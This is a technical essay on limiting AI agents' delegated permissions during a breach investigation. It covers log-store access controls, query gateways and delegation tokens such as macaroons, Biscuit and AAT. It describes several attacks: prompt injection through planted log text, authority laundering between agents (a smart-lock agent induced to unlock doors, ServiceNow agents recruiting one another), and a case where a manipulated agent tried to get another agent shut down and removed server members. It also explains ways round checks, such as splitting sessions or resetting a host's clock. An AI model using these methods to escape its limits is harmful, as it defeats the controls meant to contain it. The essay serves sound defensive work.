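The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that anyone can eliminate prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, it compares a language model to Hardy's confused deputy, except that designers can fix an ordinary program, while a model is "inherently confusable". It recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports the centre's advice that a model should have no more privileges than the parties interacting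 with it. If an intruder who writes log entries counts as one of those parties, the log reader shouldn't have access to any logs. The company presumably has to accept some risk, and limiting the grant to one host and one day keeps the risk to confidentiality small.

A stricter format would make the report easier to check. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the log fields behind any judgement that an event is harmless, and that it recommend inaction only when software can verify the evidence. This works best for positive findings. If the log reader reports that the host looked up a known malicious domain, a simple program can fetch the cited record and confirm it. "Nothing found" is harder to verify because it is a claim about every record in the period. The program could check that the log reader processed as many records as the log store returned, which would detect skipped records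 but not misjudged ones. It could also compare every domain name in the records with a list of known malicious domains, without using a model, but it would miss any that aren't listed.

For serious alerts, Pandey and Bhujang also want a person to review the case before a model's conclusion can stop its escalation. The reviewer needs to see at least some of the DNS records, because a person who reads only the log reader's summary can't detect an omission any better than the coordinator can.

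## When the forensics agent also has permissions of its own

Monotonic narrowing limits only what the coordinator hands to the forensics agent. Under AEGIS's rule DEL-011, the forensics agent may also hold independent permissions, which come from a source other than the delegation. In the draft's example, the forensics agent validly holds both "telemetry.query" for host 10.0.5.42, which the coordinator passes on, and "forensics.deep_scan", which the company gives it separately and the coordinator doesn't have.

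Under DEL-012, the audit record must list the whole delegation chain even when the forensics agent uses an independent permission. The security team at the top remains accountable for the scan, although no agent in the chain passed that permission down.

### Why an agent might need its own permissions

Of the three agents, the coordinator can already do the most damage if hijacked. If every permission had to come down the chain, the coordinator would also need permission to use every specialist tool that any later agent might use. An attacker who hijacked it could then scan all 2,000 machines directly. If only the forensics agent can scan, the attacker also has to get that agent to run the scan.

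*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of agents, also allows for this. When an agent needs broader authority than its delegator has, the system should obtain a new grant from an independent authority "rather than pretending the parent delegated it". *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that spend money, is stricter. It accepts a sub-agent only if a person has signed the sub-agent's policy and its capabilities are a subset of its parent's. This rule is easier to check, but the agents at the top accumulate every permission that any agent below them uses.

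### Two permitted acts that leak data

AEGIS also gives an example in which an independent permission causes harm. The forensics agent has delegated permission to read one host's telemetry and an independent permission, "network.send", to send data to internal services. The rules allow it to read the host's records and send them to an internal service, which then forwards them outside the company. In a similar example, the enforcement point would block an agent from sending customer records to an attacker's address, but it lets the agent put the same records in the text of an internal notification.

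A subset check doesn't account for the forensics agent's independent permissions. Let C be the set of requests allowed by the coordinator's grant, D the set allowed by the forensics agent's delegated grant, and I the set allowed by its independent permissions. The check tests only whether D ⊆ C, but the forensics agent can make any request in D ∪ I.

Adding I to the comparison wouldn't solve the problem. It would rule out the deep scan, because the coordinator can't scan. And if the coordinator held both "telemetry.query" and "network.send", the leak could still pass the check, because it takes two requests and the check compares them one at a time. Independent permissions mainly make the leak harder to foresee, since the coordinator may not know that the forensics agent can send data.

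A simpler problem arises when the two kinds of permission overlap. Suppose the forensics agent also has a standing account for every host's DNS logs. AEGIS's check at query time would accept that account. In the 2,000-host company, the data the agent can reach would rise from 144 host-source-hours to 4,320,072, although its delegated grant hasn't changed. AEGIS calls this combination of narrow delegated authority and broad independent authority "the most important failure mode in delegation governance".

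### Asking a better-equipped agent

An agent can also get around its limits by asking another agent to act for it, which AEGIS calls authority laundering. Suppose the forensics agent's grant excludes login records, but an identity agent can read them for every host. The forensics agent asks for the records, and the identity agent sends them. The forensics agent doesn't have to pass on any permissions, and an empty grant is a subset of every grant, so the subset check passes.

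A chain of agents can misuse a permission even if none of them is malicious. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the finance agent makes the payment with its own valid credential. The payment service can verify who is calling, but not that the request came from a stranger's email. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem, with several programs instead of one.

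Language models are especially prone to this because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). The paper also describes a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission configures and launches a new agent that has it. This works only where agents can create other agents.

Researchers have demonstrated laundering in working software. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), a search agent from an untrusted supplier sent messages that induced a trusted smart-lock agent to use the lock agent's own privileges, which included unlocking doors. An honest search agent could start the same attack after reading a planted instruction. The security company AppOmni found a similar weakness in ServiceNow's AI product, Now Assist, whose agents can discover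 and recruit one another. The attack worked even with the product's protection features switched on. According to AppOmni's Aaron Costello, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), this "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for such systems. Both attacks were demonstrations, so they don't show how often real attackers do this.

A rule against laundering is hard to write because legitimate use of a specialist looks the same. AEGIS suggests denying an action if the chain of requests leads back to an agent without the relevant authority. But the coordinator has no authority to scan, so this policy would block the scan that DEL-011 is meant to allow. Legitimate use differs from laundering only in whether the company has decided that this agent may ask for this service.

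The company could record that decision as a separate permission. The coordinator would then be allowed to ask the forensics agent for a deep scan of certain hosts, but not to run one itself. It could narrow that permission and pass it on like any other. The identity agent could also refuse a request from the forensics agent because nobody had given the forensics agent permission to make it.

### Does Agents of Chaos show this problem?

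AEGIS cites the tenth case in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) to support its warning about mixed permissions. AEGIS says the case "demonstrated implicit authority composition" and describes the study's cases as production failures.

The original instead describes a test in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents in a laboratory environment. In case 10, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash, which the researcher didn't own, to help write a "constitution" for the chat server Ash managed. Ash stored a link to the document in its memory file. The researcher, who could still edit the document, then added "holidays" on which Ash should behave in particular ways. On one of them, Ash emailed another agent to try to get that agent to shut down. When the researcher added a list of banned members and asked Ash to enforce it, Ash removed people from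 the server.

Case 10 therefore doesn't show delegated and independent permissions combining. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents unrestricted command-line access and didn't restrict tool use. The constitution gave Ash instructions rather than permissions, so Case 10 was a prompt injection through an editable file. AEGIS's rule on mixed permissions wouldn't have applied, because Ash had no delegated permission to mix with its own.

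The case is slightly better evidence for laundering because Ash used its authority to remove members on behalf of a researcher who had no such authority. The smart-lock and ServiceNow demonstrations are even closer to laundering, since in them one agent gets another to act.

### Many narrow grants

Suppose the coordinator is looking for other machines that contacted the intruder's domain. It creates 2,000 log readers and gives each of them access to a different host's DNS logs for the same day, which is 24 host-source-hours. Together they can reach 48,000 host-source-hours, which is the whole network's DNS logs for that day.

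This combined access doesn't exceed the coordinator's own, since every part of it comes from the coordinator's grant. But if the log readers send raw records to the agent that writes the summary, that agent ends up with the network's DNS logs, even though it may have no permission to search any of them. An attacker could then get the logs by taking over that one agent instead of 2,000.

Records that seem harmless separately can also reveal something sensitive together. A log reader might have a record that a host looked up a cancer clinic, while an inventory agent has a record of whose laptop it is. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested this with 119 artificial scenarios, some sensitive and some harmless. Each scenario split information between agents so that none could work out the answer alone, and another agent questioned them in turn. When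 the agents' only defense was to reason step by step before answering, two of the three models tested blocked just 31–39% of the sensitive queries.

Patil and colleagues then had each agent estimate what the questioner already knew and might be trying to find out. This raised the blocking rate to 89–97% but lowered the share of harmless tasks the questioner completed from roughly 65–76% to 53–62%. When the agents shared their query histories and any agent could veto an answer, the blocking rate was 86–90% and the questioner completed 66–70% of the harmless tasks. The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan in advance, so an attacker who had to devise one would probably do worse. The models they tested date from 2025.

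Limiting each agent's disclosures separately doesn't solve this. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows that a sequence of agents can leak significantly more overall even if each agent stays within a limit on how much its output reveals about its own sensitive data.

### Three remedies

The table compares what each remedy does about the three problems.

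| Remedy | Leak through an internal service | Authority laundering | Pooled results | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check combined actions | stops combinations on the list | stops it if the list covers actions by different agents | little effect | blocks some legitimate work |
| Cumulative budgets | limit the amount | limit the amount | limit the amount if parallel agents share a budget | block large legitimate searches |
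| Act only under the task's grant | stops it unless the grant allows both acts | stops it | no effect | rules out specialist tools the delegator lacks |

Under AEGIS's rules CAP-010 and CAP-011, an agent that has permission to do A and permission to do B doesn't automatically have permission to do A and then B. AUTH-024 applies the same rule when some permissions are delegated and others are the agent's own. To check combined actions, a developer can require a separate grant for the combination, compare each action with the agent's recent history, or have the agent declare which earlier actions the new one builds on. A hijacked agent could leave out that declaration, so checking against a history that other software keeps seems safer.

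Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* tests a version of this. Software outside the model records the types of action in a session and refuses any action that would complete a prohibited combination. On InjecAgent, a set of simulated attacks, all 544 attempts to steal data succeeded without the defence and none succeeded with it. When Muruaga removed one pair of actions from the prohibited list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded.

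A second test used AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and chat tasks. To imitate a hijacked model, the test inserted the attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate one. Attempts to send data or money out succeeded 75–100% of the time without Muruaga's full set of checks and never with it. The share of the user's tasks that agents completed fell by 13.9 percentage points with the checks, or by 8.6 points if a simulated person could approve high-impact actions. All of the tests were synthetic.

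In the breach investigation, a ban on sending data after reading telemetry would stop the leak, but it would also prevent the forensics agent from filing its findings in the company's ticket system. The company could exempt the ticket system, but that would reopen the leak if the system emails outside contractors.

Somebody also has to anticipate each dangerous combination. AEGIS acknowledges this with an example in which an agent queries patient records with a hospital's permission and exports them with a research institute's, although neither organisation approved the transfer. Software could send every action involving two accountable organisations to a person for review, which would require less foresight but would interrupt legitimate joint research.

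An attacker can also evade checks by waiting for a new session. AEGIS requires checks only over the current session, and Muruaga's software allowed an attack that read the data in one session and sent it in the next. Checking longer histories would catch more attacks, but *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that it isn't obvious how much of a sub-agent's history should count against the agent that delegated to it. The paper also warns that many rules, each assigning an action a small risk, can together block an action that no single rule would block.

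**Cumulative budgets.** Muruaga also limits the total damage that agents in a chain can do. Each resource has a damage score between 0 and 1, and each agent has a ceiling. An agent can use a resource only if it is within the agent's scope and

damage score ≤ the agent's ceiling − budget already used.

Each agent inherits the amount that earlier agents have used. By default, its ceiling is 70% of the previous agent's. If the coordinator's ceiling is 1, the forensics agent's is 0.7 and the log reader's is 0.49. In Muruaga's illustration, a customer's personal record scores 0.72, so neither of the later agents could open one. A shared team document scores 0.40. Assuming that opening a document adds its score to the amount used, the log reader could open one such document but not two. If the coordinator had already opened one, the log reader could open none.

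When agents run in parallel, the software also needs to reserve each agent's share of their parent's budget. Suppose the coordinator has a budget of 240 host-source-hours and creates 2,000 log readers that need 24 each. If the software only compares each request with the full budget, every request passes and the log readers receive a total of 48,000. If it reserves 24 for each log reader, it refuses the eleventh request. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires the budgets of parallel agents to add up to no more than what their parent has left, and *AESP* also deducts each sub-agent's use from its parent's budget.

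Keeping this account correct is harder when messages get lost. If a log reader runs a search but its reply never arrives, the forensics agent may order the search again. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, reserve part of the budget for a specific operation before it starts and give it an identifier so that software can recognise a repeat. In their tests, spending stayed within the budget despite crashes, retries and network failures.

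A budget works best against pooled results, but it would also block the coordinator's legitimate search of all 2,000 hosts unless somebody raised the limit. It is less effective against the leak through an internal service, because the forensics agent could send out all 144 host-source-hours it can read without exceeding a budget large enough for its job.

The forensics agent could keep its independent permissions for other work but use them in this investigation only if the coordinator's grant also allowed them. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) illustrates the reasoning with an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent can read the personnel database but the employee can't, so the agent should refuse. Muruaga's intersection of scopes already works this way.

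This stops laundering, and it stops the leak unless the coordinator's grant includes sending. But it also stops the deep scan, so the company would have to give the coordinator access to the scanner, which independent permissions were supposed to avoid.

A compromise is to let the forensics agent's independent permission determine which operations it can run, and the delegated grant determine which targets it can run them on. The agent could then run a deep scan, but only on host 10.0.5.42 and only until its delegated grant expires. The coordinator never gets permission to run the scan, and a hijacked forensics agent can't scan the finance director's machine. "network.send" needs different treatment, because its target is a destination and the coordinator's grant doesn't specify any. The simplest answer is probably to withhold it from any agent that reads logs, and have an ordinary program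 deliver the forensics agent's report only to the coordinator.

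## Whether the log store can enforce host and time limits

In the repaired chain, the log reader may read one host's DNS logs from 14:00 on 9 April to 14:00 on 10 April. Of three widely used log stores, only Elastic can enforce all of those limits itself. Splunk and Microsoft Sentinel can restrict access by log source and host, but not to a fixed period. A company that uses Splunk or Sentinel therefore needs a gateway, a program between the agents and the store that checks each query.

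| | Splunk | Elastic | Microsoft Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit by log source | yes | yes | yes |
| Limit by host | yes, if the right field is indexed | yes | yes, if a text column identifies the host |
| Fixed start and end | no | yes | no |
| Limit for a single task | needs a new role | yes, in a key that expires | needs a new role assignment |
| How permissions combine | roles add up by default | roles add up, but a key can't exceed its owner's permissions | roles add up |

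### Source, host and period

Elastic stores records in collections called indexes, so a company can keep its DNS logs in a separate index. A role can also include a search query that lets its holder read only matching records, according to Elastic's *Controlling access at the document and field level*. Elastic's *Create an API key* explains that a user can attach the same kind of query to an API key, a credential for a program, and choose when the key expires.

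The log reader's key would cover the DNS index and include a query for the host's address and the two times. A key created at 14:00 on 10 April with a six-hour life would expire at 20:00, as the grant requires. Leaving out the expiry or the permissions is dangerous, because a key without an expiry never expires and a key without listed permissions gets all of its creator's permissions.

Elastic's limit also leaks some information. A search can return totals for the whole index, and Elastic warns that a restricted user could count how many hidden records contain a given term. In a DNS index, those terms could include domain names, so the log reader might learn how many times the company's other machines had looked up a cancer clinic, but not which machines.

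Elastic doesn't allow "now" in a role's date limits, which rules out a moving window such as the last 24 hours. According to *authorize.conf*, Splunk's reference for role settings, a role's filter can name log sources and hosts but not times. Two separate settings cap the time span a search can cover and how far back from the present it can reach. These caps correspond to the two readings of the published time limit that don't set a fixed period.

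The grant expires at 20:00 on 10 April. To let the log reader read its full 24 hours of logs until then, an administrator has to set the limit to 30 hours back, which reaches 14:00 on 9 April at expiry. But at 14:00 on 10 April, the same setting reaches back to 08:00 on 9 April, and the log reader can also read new records as they arrive. Over the life of the grant, it can read 36 hours of logs instead of 24.

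Microsoft Sentinel keeps its logs in the Log Analytics service, where an administrator can attach conditions to a role. These conditions can limit access by table, which corresponds to the log source, and by the values in a record's columns. They can compare only text, so they can't express a date range. A company could work around this by copying the hour of each record into a text column as the record arrives, then allowing 24 values of that column. It would have to set this up before the breach.

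Sentinel also has a newer feature, scoping, which labels records and limits users to records with certain labels. It is even less suitable here, because Microsoft applies the labels only to newly arriving records. If the security team wrote the rule after discovering the breach on 10 April, the previous day's records would have no label and the log reader couldn't read them. A company can also create only 100 scopes, too few to give each of 2,000 hosts its own.

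Setting limits for a single task is easiest in Elastic, since each task can have its own key. In Sentinel, a new condition can take 15 minutes to take effect. According to Splunk's guide for versions up to 9.4.2, a changed role takes effect only after a restart, which few security teams would want during a breach investigation.

### Adding permissions and intersecting them

All three stores normally combine the permissions from a user's roles. Suppose an administrator gives the log reader a Sentinel role that covers one host's DNS records, but the log reader also belongs to a group that can read every log. In a similar example from Microsoft, the user can read everything. The narrow role has no effect until somebody removes the group's broader access.

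Splunk combines time limits in the same way. If a user has three roles that allow searches of 30 seconds, 60 seconds and one hour, the user gets an hour. Splunk also joins the roles' filters with "or" by default. An administrator can change this to "and", so that every filter narrows the result, but that setting doesn't affect the time limits.

Combining roles can even give a user access that none of the roles gives alone. In an example from Elastic, one role lets a user read only the address field of every record in an index, and another lets the user read every field of only some records. A user with both roles can read every field of every record. Elastic suggests putting the records in separate indexes if a company needs to limit access by both field and record.

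An Elastic key, by contrast, allows only what both its own list of permissions and its owner's permissions allow, as in Muruaga's software. If the forensics agent had an Elastic user account that covered only network flows, as in the published chain, a key it created for DNS logs wouldn't give it access to any logs. Giving the owner another role later doesn't seem to widen an existing key. Roger reports on Elastic's forum, in *APIKey retains the cluster privileges at the time is was created*, that his key still returned no results after he had corrected his role, while a new key worked.

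This protection covers only one step, from the owner to the key. In Elastic, a key can't create another key that has any permissions. If the forensics agent holds a key, it can't issue one to the log reader, so some service with a user account has to create both. Elastic compares each key with the service's permissions, which have to cover everything the agents might need. The service could give the forensics agent a key for network flows and the log reader a key for DNS logs, and Elastic would accept both. The service has to compare the two grants itself to catch the mistake in the published chain.

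### A gateway in front of the store

Splunk already supplies a gateway for AI agents, its MCP server, but it doesn't solve the time problem. According to Radidiya's *Splunk MCP Server 2.0*, the server runs each query with the permissions of the user who called it and checks the query's commands against an approved list. An agent working for an analyst can therefore read whatever the analyst can. Splunk's *Connecting to the MCP Server and settings* lists the other limits, which cover how often agents can call tools, how long a call can run, and how many rows it returns by default. The row limit could mislead the log reader, because a lookup of the intruder's server might be in a row it never received.

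A gateway that enforces the log reader's grant has to do more:

1. It identifies the agent and finds its grant.
2. It parses the query and lists every log source the query would read, including those in joins, subqueries and saved searches.
3. It limits each source to the permitted host and period, or checks that the query already does so.
4. It refuses the query if any part falls outside the grant or if it can't interpret some part.

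Adding a condition to the end of the query text isn't safe. Suppose the log reader searches for "domain A or domain B" and the gateway adds "and host 10.0.5.42". Query languages usually apply "and" before "or", so the search would return every host's lookups of domain A. Brackets would fix this example, but a join could still bring in another log source before the condition applied.

It is safer to cut down the data before the agent's query runs. Microsoft's query language has a statement called "restrict" for this purpose, which Microsoft intends mainly for programs that accept queries from users. For the log reader, the gateway could send:

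```
let Granted = view () {
    DnsEvents
    | where ClientIP == "10.0.5.42"
    | where TimeGenerated >= datetime(2026-04-09 14:00)
        and TimeGenerated < datetime(2026-04-10 14:00)
};
restrict access to (Granted);
// the log reader's query goes here
```

The first part defines a view, which works like a table containing only the permitted records. The "restrict" line then hides everything else from the log reader's query. If planted text led the log reader to try to join the DNS records with login records, the query would fail because the login table would be hidden.

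The gateway could also set the period outside the query. Microsoft's *Query* describes a time setting that applies in addition to any times in the query, so the agent shouldn't be able to widen the period. However, SecAutEng (2023) reported in *Issues with timespan on log analytics query API* that the setting had no effect and a search returned several weeks of records. This is one user's old, unconfirmed report, but it is a reason to test the setting before relying on it.

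Another option is to stop the log reader from writing queries. Radidiya explains that companies can give agents their own tools built from search templates. A tool for this task could accept a domain name from the log reader and take the host and times from the grant. The gateway would have much less to interpret, but it would still have to ensure that text in the domain field couldn't change the query. The log reader also couldn't run searches that nobody had anticipated, which investigations often need.

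Whatever its design, the gateway needs a credential that covers everything the agents may read. An attacker who took over the gateway would gain about as much as one who stole the coordinator's credential. But the gateway is an ordinary program, so it won't act on instructions planted in the logs. The agents must have no other way into the store, or they could bypass the gateway.

The same records may also exist in places the limit doesn't cover. Splunk can send searches to other connected deployments, and a role that doesn't specify which ones may search them all. Version 2.0 of its gateway lets a single query span several deployments. Microsoft warns that Sentinel's conditions don't protect copies of records that investigators save as bookmarks or that the system attaches to incidents. If an investigator bookmarked the finance director's lookups, anyone with access to the bookmarks table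 could read them, including a log reader.

### Which machine and which time

A store can enforce a host limit correctly and still return the wrong records if the limit is applied to the wrong field. A field called "host" often identifies the machine that wrote the log. In a log written by the company's DNS server, that field contains the server's name in every record, and another field contains the address of the machine that made the lookup. A grant for host 10.0.5.42 would then return no records, and a grant for the DNS server would return every machine's lookups.

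Splunk warns that users can bypass a filter written with "=" by using knowledge objects, saved definitions that can change how Splunk interprets a field. It recommends "::" instead, but that works only for fields Splunk indexed when the record arrived. The address of the machine that made the lookup often isn't one of them, so the company may have to start indexing that address before it can rely on the filter.

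A machine can also have several names. Microsoft's *Configure granular RBAC in Azure Monitor* (RBAC is role-based access control) shows how to hide a chief executive's DNS records from junior analysts. The written steps use the column "ComputerName" and the value "CEOlaptop", but the finished code uses "Computer" and "CEOlaptop1". This is probably a slip, but it could matter because the condition allows every machine except the named one, so a wrong name lets the analysts read the records. A condition that allows only the named machine is safer because a wrong name returns nothing. However, the log reader might then report that it found no suspicious lookups.

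Addresses are no more reliable than names, because many networks assign them to machines temporarily. Suppose a colleague's laptop had 10.0.5.42 until 09:00 on 10 April, when the suspect machine received it. The log reader's grant would cover 19 hours of the colleague's lookups and 5 hours of the suspect machine's. The suspect machine's earlier lookups would be logged under a different address, which the grant doesn't allow.

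To avoid this, whoever issues the grant should check the network's record of address assignments and list each address the machine used and when it used it. The enforcement point then has to allow each address only for its own period, or the log reader could again read the colleague's lookups.

Most log records also have two times. The event time is when the lookup happened, and the ingestion time is when the store received the record. If the record of a lookup at 13:50 on 10 April doesn't reach the store until 16:00, a limit based on ingestion time will exclude it, even though the lookup happened within the permitted day. A limit based on event time will include it, but only in searches after 16:00. The log reader should therefore repeat its search shortly before its grant expires.

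Event time suits an investigation better, but it depends on the clock of whichever machine wrote the record. If the suspect host logs its own lookups, an intruder could set the host's clock back two days so that the lookups fall outside the log reader's window. The gateway could check for this by counting records from the host that arrived during the permitted day but have an event time outside it. It could report the count to the forensics agent without showing the log reader the records.

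## Tokens that each agent can narrow before passing on

The gateway in front of the log store has to find out what each agent's grant allows. The agents could carry their grants as tokens that any holder can narrow and the gateway can check. If the gateway looked grants up in a central register instead, the forensics agent would have to register a new grant before the log reader could start.

### Macaroons

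Birgisson and colleagues introduced one such token, the macaroon, in a 2014 paper. A macaroon carries a list of conditions, called caveats, and a tag that shows nobody has removed any of them. The tag comes from a keyed hash (HMAC), a function that turns a secret key and a text into a short string. Nobody can compute the string without the key or recover the key from the string.

Suppose the log store makes a macaroon for the coordinator. It computes a tag from its secret key K and an identifier:

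t₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

To delegate, the coordinator writes a condition c₁, which allows network flows and DNS logs for host 10.0.5.42 from 7 to 10 April. It then uses its own tag as the key for a new one:

t₁ = HMAC(t₀, c₁)

The forensics agent receives the identifier, c₁ and t₁, but not t₀. It adds a condition c₂, which allows only DNS logs from 9 April onwards, and computes t₂ = HMAC(t₁, c₂). The log reader receives the identifier, both conditions and t₂.

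The log reader can add more conditions in the same way, but it can't remove c₂. A macaroon without c₂ needs the tag t₁, and nobody can calculate t₁ from t₂. When the log reader searches, the log store recomputes the tags from K. It allows the search if the last tag matches and the request satisfies both conditions.

A request must satisfy both c₁ and c₂, so the log store never has to compare them, and even a badly written condition can't widen the grant. This amounts to intersecting the grants, so the log reader in the published chain would hold a valid macaroon that allowed no searches.

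A service also needs the secret key K to check a macaroon, and anyone with K can create new ones. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), which proposes another token format, therefore calls every verifier "a potential forger". This hardly matters if the log store both issues and checks the macaroons, but it matters if several companies have to check them. Macaroons are also bearer tokens, so anyone who copies t₂ can use it.

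### Biscuit

Biscuit, an open-source token format, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. The issuer signs a token with its private key, and any service with the matching public key can check the token but can't forge one.

The issuer signs the token's first block, which contains the grant and a new public key. The token also carries the matching private key, which the holder uses to sign the next block. Each added block has a new key pair, and the holder passes on only the newest private key. As with macaroons, a recipient can add a block but can't remove an earlier one.

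A request has to pass the checks in every block, so Biscuit doesn't need to compare grants either. Issuers write the checks in a variant of Datalog, a logic language. Niyikiza points out that this means every enforcement point needs a logic engine. Companies also commonly use Biscuit tokens as bearer tokens.

### Attenuating Authorization Tokens

In Niyikiza's own format, the Attenuating Authorization Token (AAT), each agent has a pair of keys. Each token names the public key of the agent that may use it, and that agent signs the next token in the chain.

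The format is an individual internet draft, not a standard. Niyikiza submitted it, and no working group has adopted it. The second version, dated 15 June 2026, expires on 17 December. Niyikiza works at Tenuo, which supplies the reference implementation.

An AAT lists the tools an agent may call and the values it may give for each argument. In the breach investigation, the tool is "telemetry.query" and its arguments are the log source, host, start time and end time. The repaired chain then becomes three tokens:

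| | Coordinator | Forensics agent | Log reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed by | security team | coordinator | forensics agent |
| Depth (maximum) | 0 (2) | 1 (2) | 2 (2) |
| Expires | 11 April, 14:00 | 11 April, 14:00 | 10 April, 20:00 |
| Source | any value | network flows or DNS logs | exactly DNS logs |
| Host | any value | exactly 10.0.5.42 | exactly 10.0.5.42 |
| Start and end | any value | 7 April, 14:00 to 10 April, 14:00 | 9 April, 14:00 to 10 April, 14:00 |
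| Hash of previous token | none | coordinator's | forensics agent's |

In the log reader's token, the permissions look like this:

```
"telemetry.query": {
  "source": {"constraint_type": "exact", "value": "siem:dns-logs"},
  "host":   {"constraint_type": "exact", "value": "10.0.5.42"},
  "start":  {"constraint_type": "range",
             "min": 1775743200, "max": 1775829600},
  "end":    {"constraint_type": "range",
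             "min": 1775743200, "max": 1775829600}
}
```

The times are in seconds since the start of 1970, because a range constraint accepts only numbers. The start and end times each need a minimum and a maximum. If the start had only a minimum and the end only a maximum, the log reader could ask for records that start on 12 April and end on 1 April, and a log store that swapped reversed dates would return eleven days of records.

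Once a token constrains any of a tool's arguments, the agent must supply exactly the arguments the token lists, and the next token must list the same ones. So if the forensics agent's token lists only these four, the log reader can't add a domain name to its search. The coordinator could include a domain argument that accepts any value, but then every search would have to supply a domain, because the format has no optional constraints.

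The format also treats each argument separately, so it can't express a grant of three days of network flows but only one day of DNS logs if both go through the same tool. The security team could get around this by defining a separate tool for each log source and listing both in the coordinator's token.

### The six rules

Niyikiza sets six rules, called invariants, for every token after the first.

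Delegation authority requires the holder of one token to sign the next. The log reader's token is valid only if the forensics agent signed it with its private key. Without this rule, anyone could add a token to the end of someone else's chain.

The depth rule limits the number of delegations in a chain. Each token's depth is one more than the previous token's and can't exceed the maximum, which later agents can lower but not raise. The log reader's token is already at the maximum depth of 2, so the log reader can't delegate. Otherwise, planted text might lead it to issue a token for an attacker's key. An attacker who could reach the gateway could then search the logs directly, even after the company had shut the log reader down.

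The depth limit doesn't restrict how many agents receive tokens at the same depth, so the forensics agent could sign 2,000 tokens like the log reader's. The limit can also backfire if the security team sets it too low. Niyikiza warns that agents unable to delegate properly may reuse broader tokens instead.

(A similar draft counts differently. Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, uses the same field name for the maximum but requires the last token's depth to be below it. The repaired chain would need a maximum of 3 there.)

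The lifetime rule prevents a token from outlasting the one before it. Niyikiza suggests a general maximum of 90 days but recommends that the last token in a chain last only as long as a single tool call should take. By that standard, the log reader's six-hour token lasts longer than necessary. The forensics agent could instead issue a series of tokens that each last a few minutes.

The capability rule is monotonic narrowing, which means that every tool in the new token must appear in the previous one and every constraint must be at least as strict. The new token may grant the same permissions as the previous one.

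Each token is linked to its parent by a hash, or fingerprint, of the parent token. Suppose the forensics agent also holds a token for the same host from a routine audit. Without the hash, someone could present the log reader's token as part of the audit. The log reader couldn't read anything extra, but the records would point to the wrong task, and cancelling the breach investigation's grant might not stop the searches.

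Proof of possession requires the log reader to sign each request with its own private key. The signature covers the token's identifier, the tool, the exact arguments and the time. Someone who copies the token but not the key can't make a new request.

They might still be able to repeat a captured request. Niyikiza recommends accepting proofs up to 30 seconds either side of the current time, which leaves the request usable for about a minute. The draft allows repeats for read-only calls where repetition is harmless. Repeating a log search could be harmful, because whoever repeats it may receive the DNS records. The gateway should therefore keep a record of the proofs it has accepted, even though the draft explicitly requires this only for calls with side effects.

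### Checking a search

The log reader sends the gateway its request, its signed proof and all three tokens. The gateway needs only the security team's public key to check the chain. The agents can narrow tokens and the gateway can check them without contacting a central server, whereas token exchange involves a server at every delegation.

Apart from some checks on size and format, the gateway proceeds as follows:

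1. It checks the coordinator's token against the security team's public key and confirms that the token has depth 0, has no previous token and hasn't expired.
2. It takes the coordinator's public key from that token and uses it to check the signature on the forensics agent's token. It then checks the depth, expiry, hash and constraints.
3. It does the same for the log reader's token, using the forensics agent's public key. DNS logs are one of the two permitted sources, the host is identical, and the day lies within the three days.
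4. It compares the request with the log reader's token.
5. It checks the proof against the log reader's public key and allows the search.

Steps 2 and 3 have already established that the log reader's token grants no more than the earlier tokens do, so the gateway doesn't compare the request with those tokens. If planted text led the log reader to ask for the finance director's machine, the token chain would still pass, but the request would fail at step 4.

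The published chain fails at step 3. The forensics agent's token would allow exactly "siem:network-flows", and the log reader's exactly "siem:dns-logs". An exact value can follow another exact value only if the two are identical, so the gateway rejects the chain before the log reader sees any records. It would do so even if the signatures, depth, host and expiry were all correct.

The check wouldn't catch the published chain's other problem, because a cap on query length would fall from 72 hours to 24 and pass.

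The format doesn't stop the forensics agent from signing the faulty token. If the agent's software doesn't compare the grants first, the log reader discovers the mistake only when it tries to search. Even so, the AAT draft supplies a method for comparing grants, which AEGIS leaves out.

### Why some narrower grants fail

Steps 2 and 3 require the gateway to compare constraints, a comparison that macaroons and Biscuit don't need. Comparing two constraints is harder than checking a request because the software has to reason about every value the constraints could accept, instead of testing just one. This is easy for short lists and number ranges, but not for general text patterns, which can match infinitely many values.

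Regular expressions are a common way to write such patterns. For basic regular expressions, a program can always check whether everything one expression matches is also matched by another, but the time the known methods take can grow exponentially with the length of the expressions. Many programming languages add features, such as requiring the same text to appear twice, that make this check impossible in general. Languages also interpret some expressions differently, so the same grant could mean different things at two gateways.

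The March 2026 version of Niyikiza's draft allowed regular expressions and simpler patterns, but software compared mainly their text rather than what they matched. One regular expression could replace another only if the two were identical. With simpler patterns, an agent allowed to search hosts matching "srv-\*" couldn't grant access to those matching "srv-\*-db", even though every name matching the second pattern also matches the first. An agent barred from hosts A and B sometimes couldn't pass on a grant that also barred host C. To narrow such a grant, somebody had to get a new token from the root issuer.

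These refusals were deliberate. If the gateway refuses a grant that is really narrower, somebody has to rewrite it, but that is less harmful than accepting a wider one and giving an agent access it shouldn't have.

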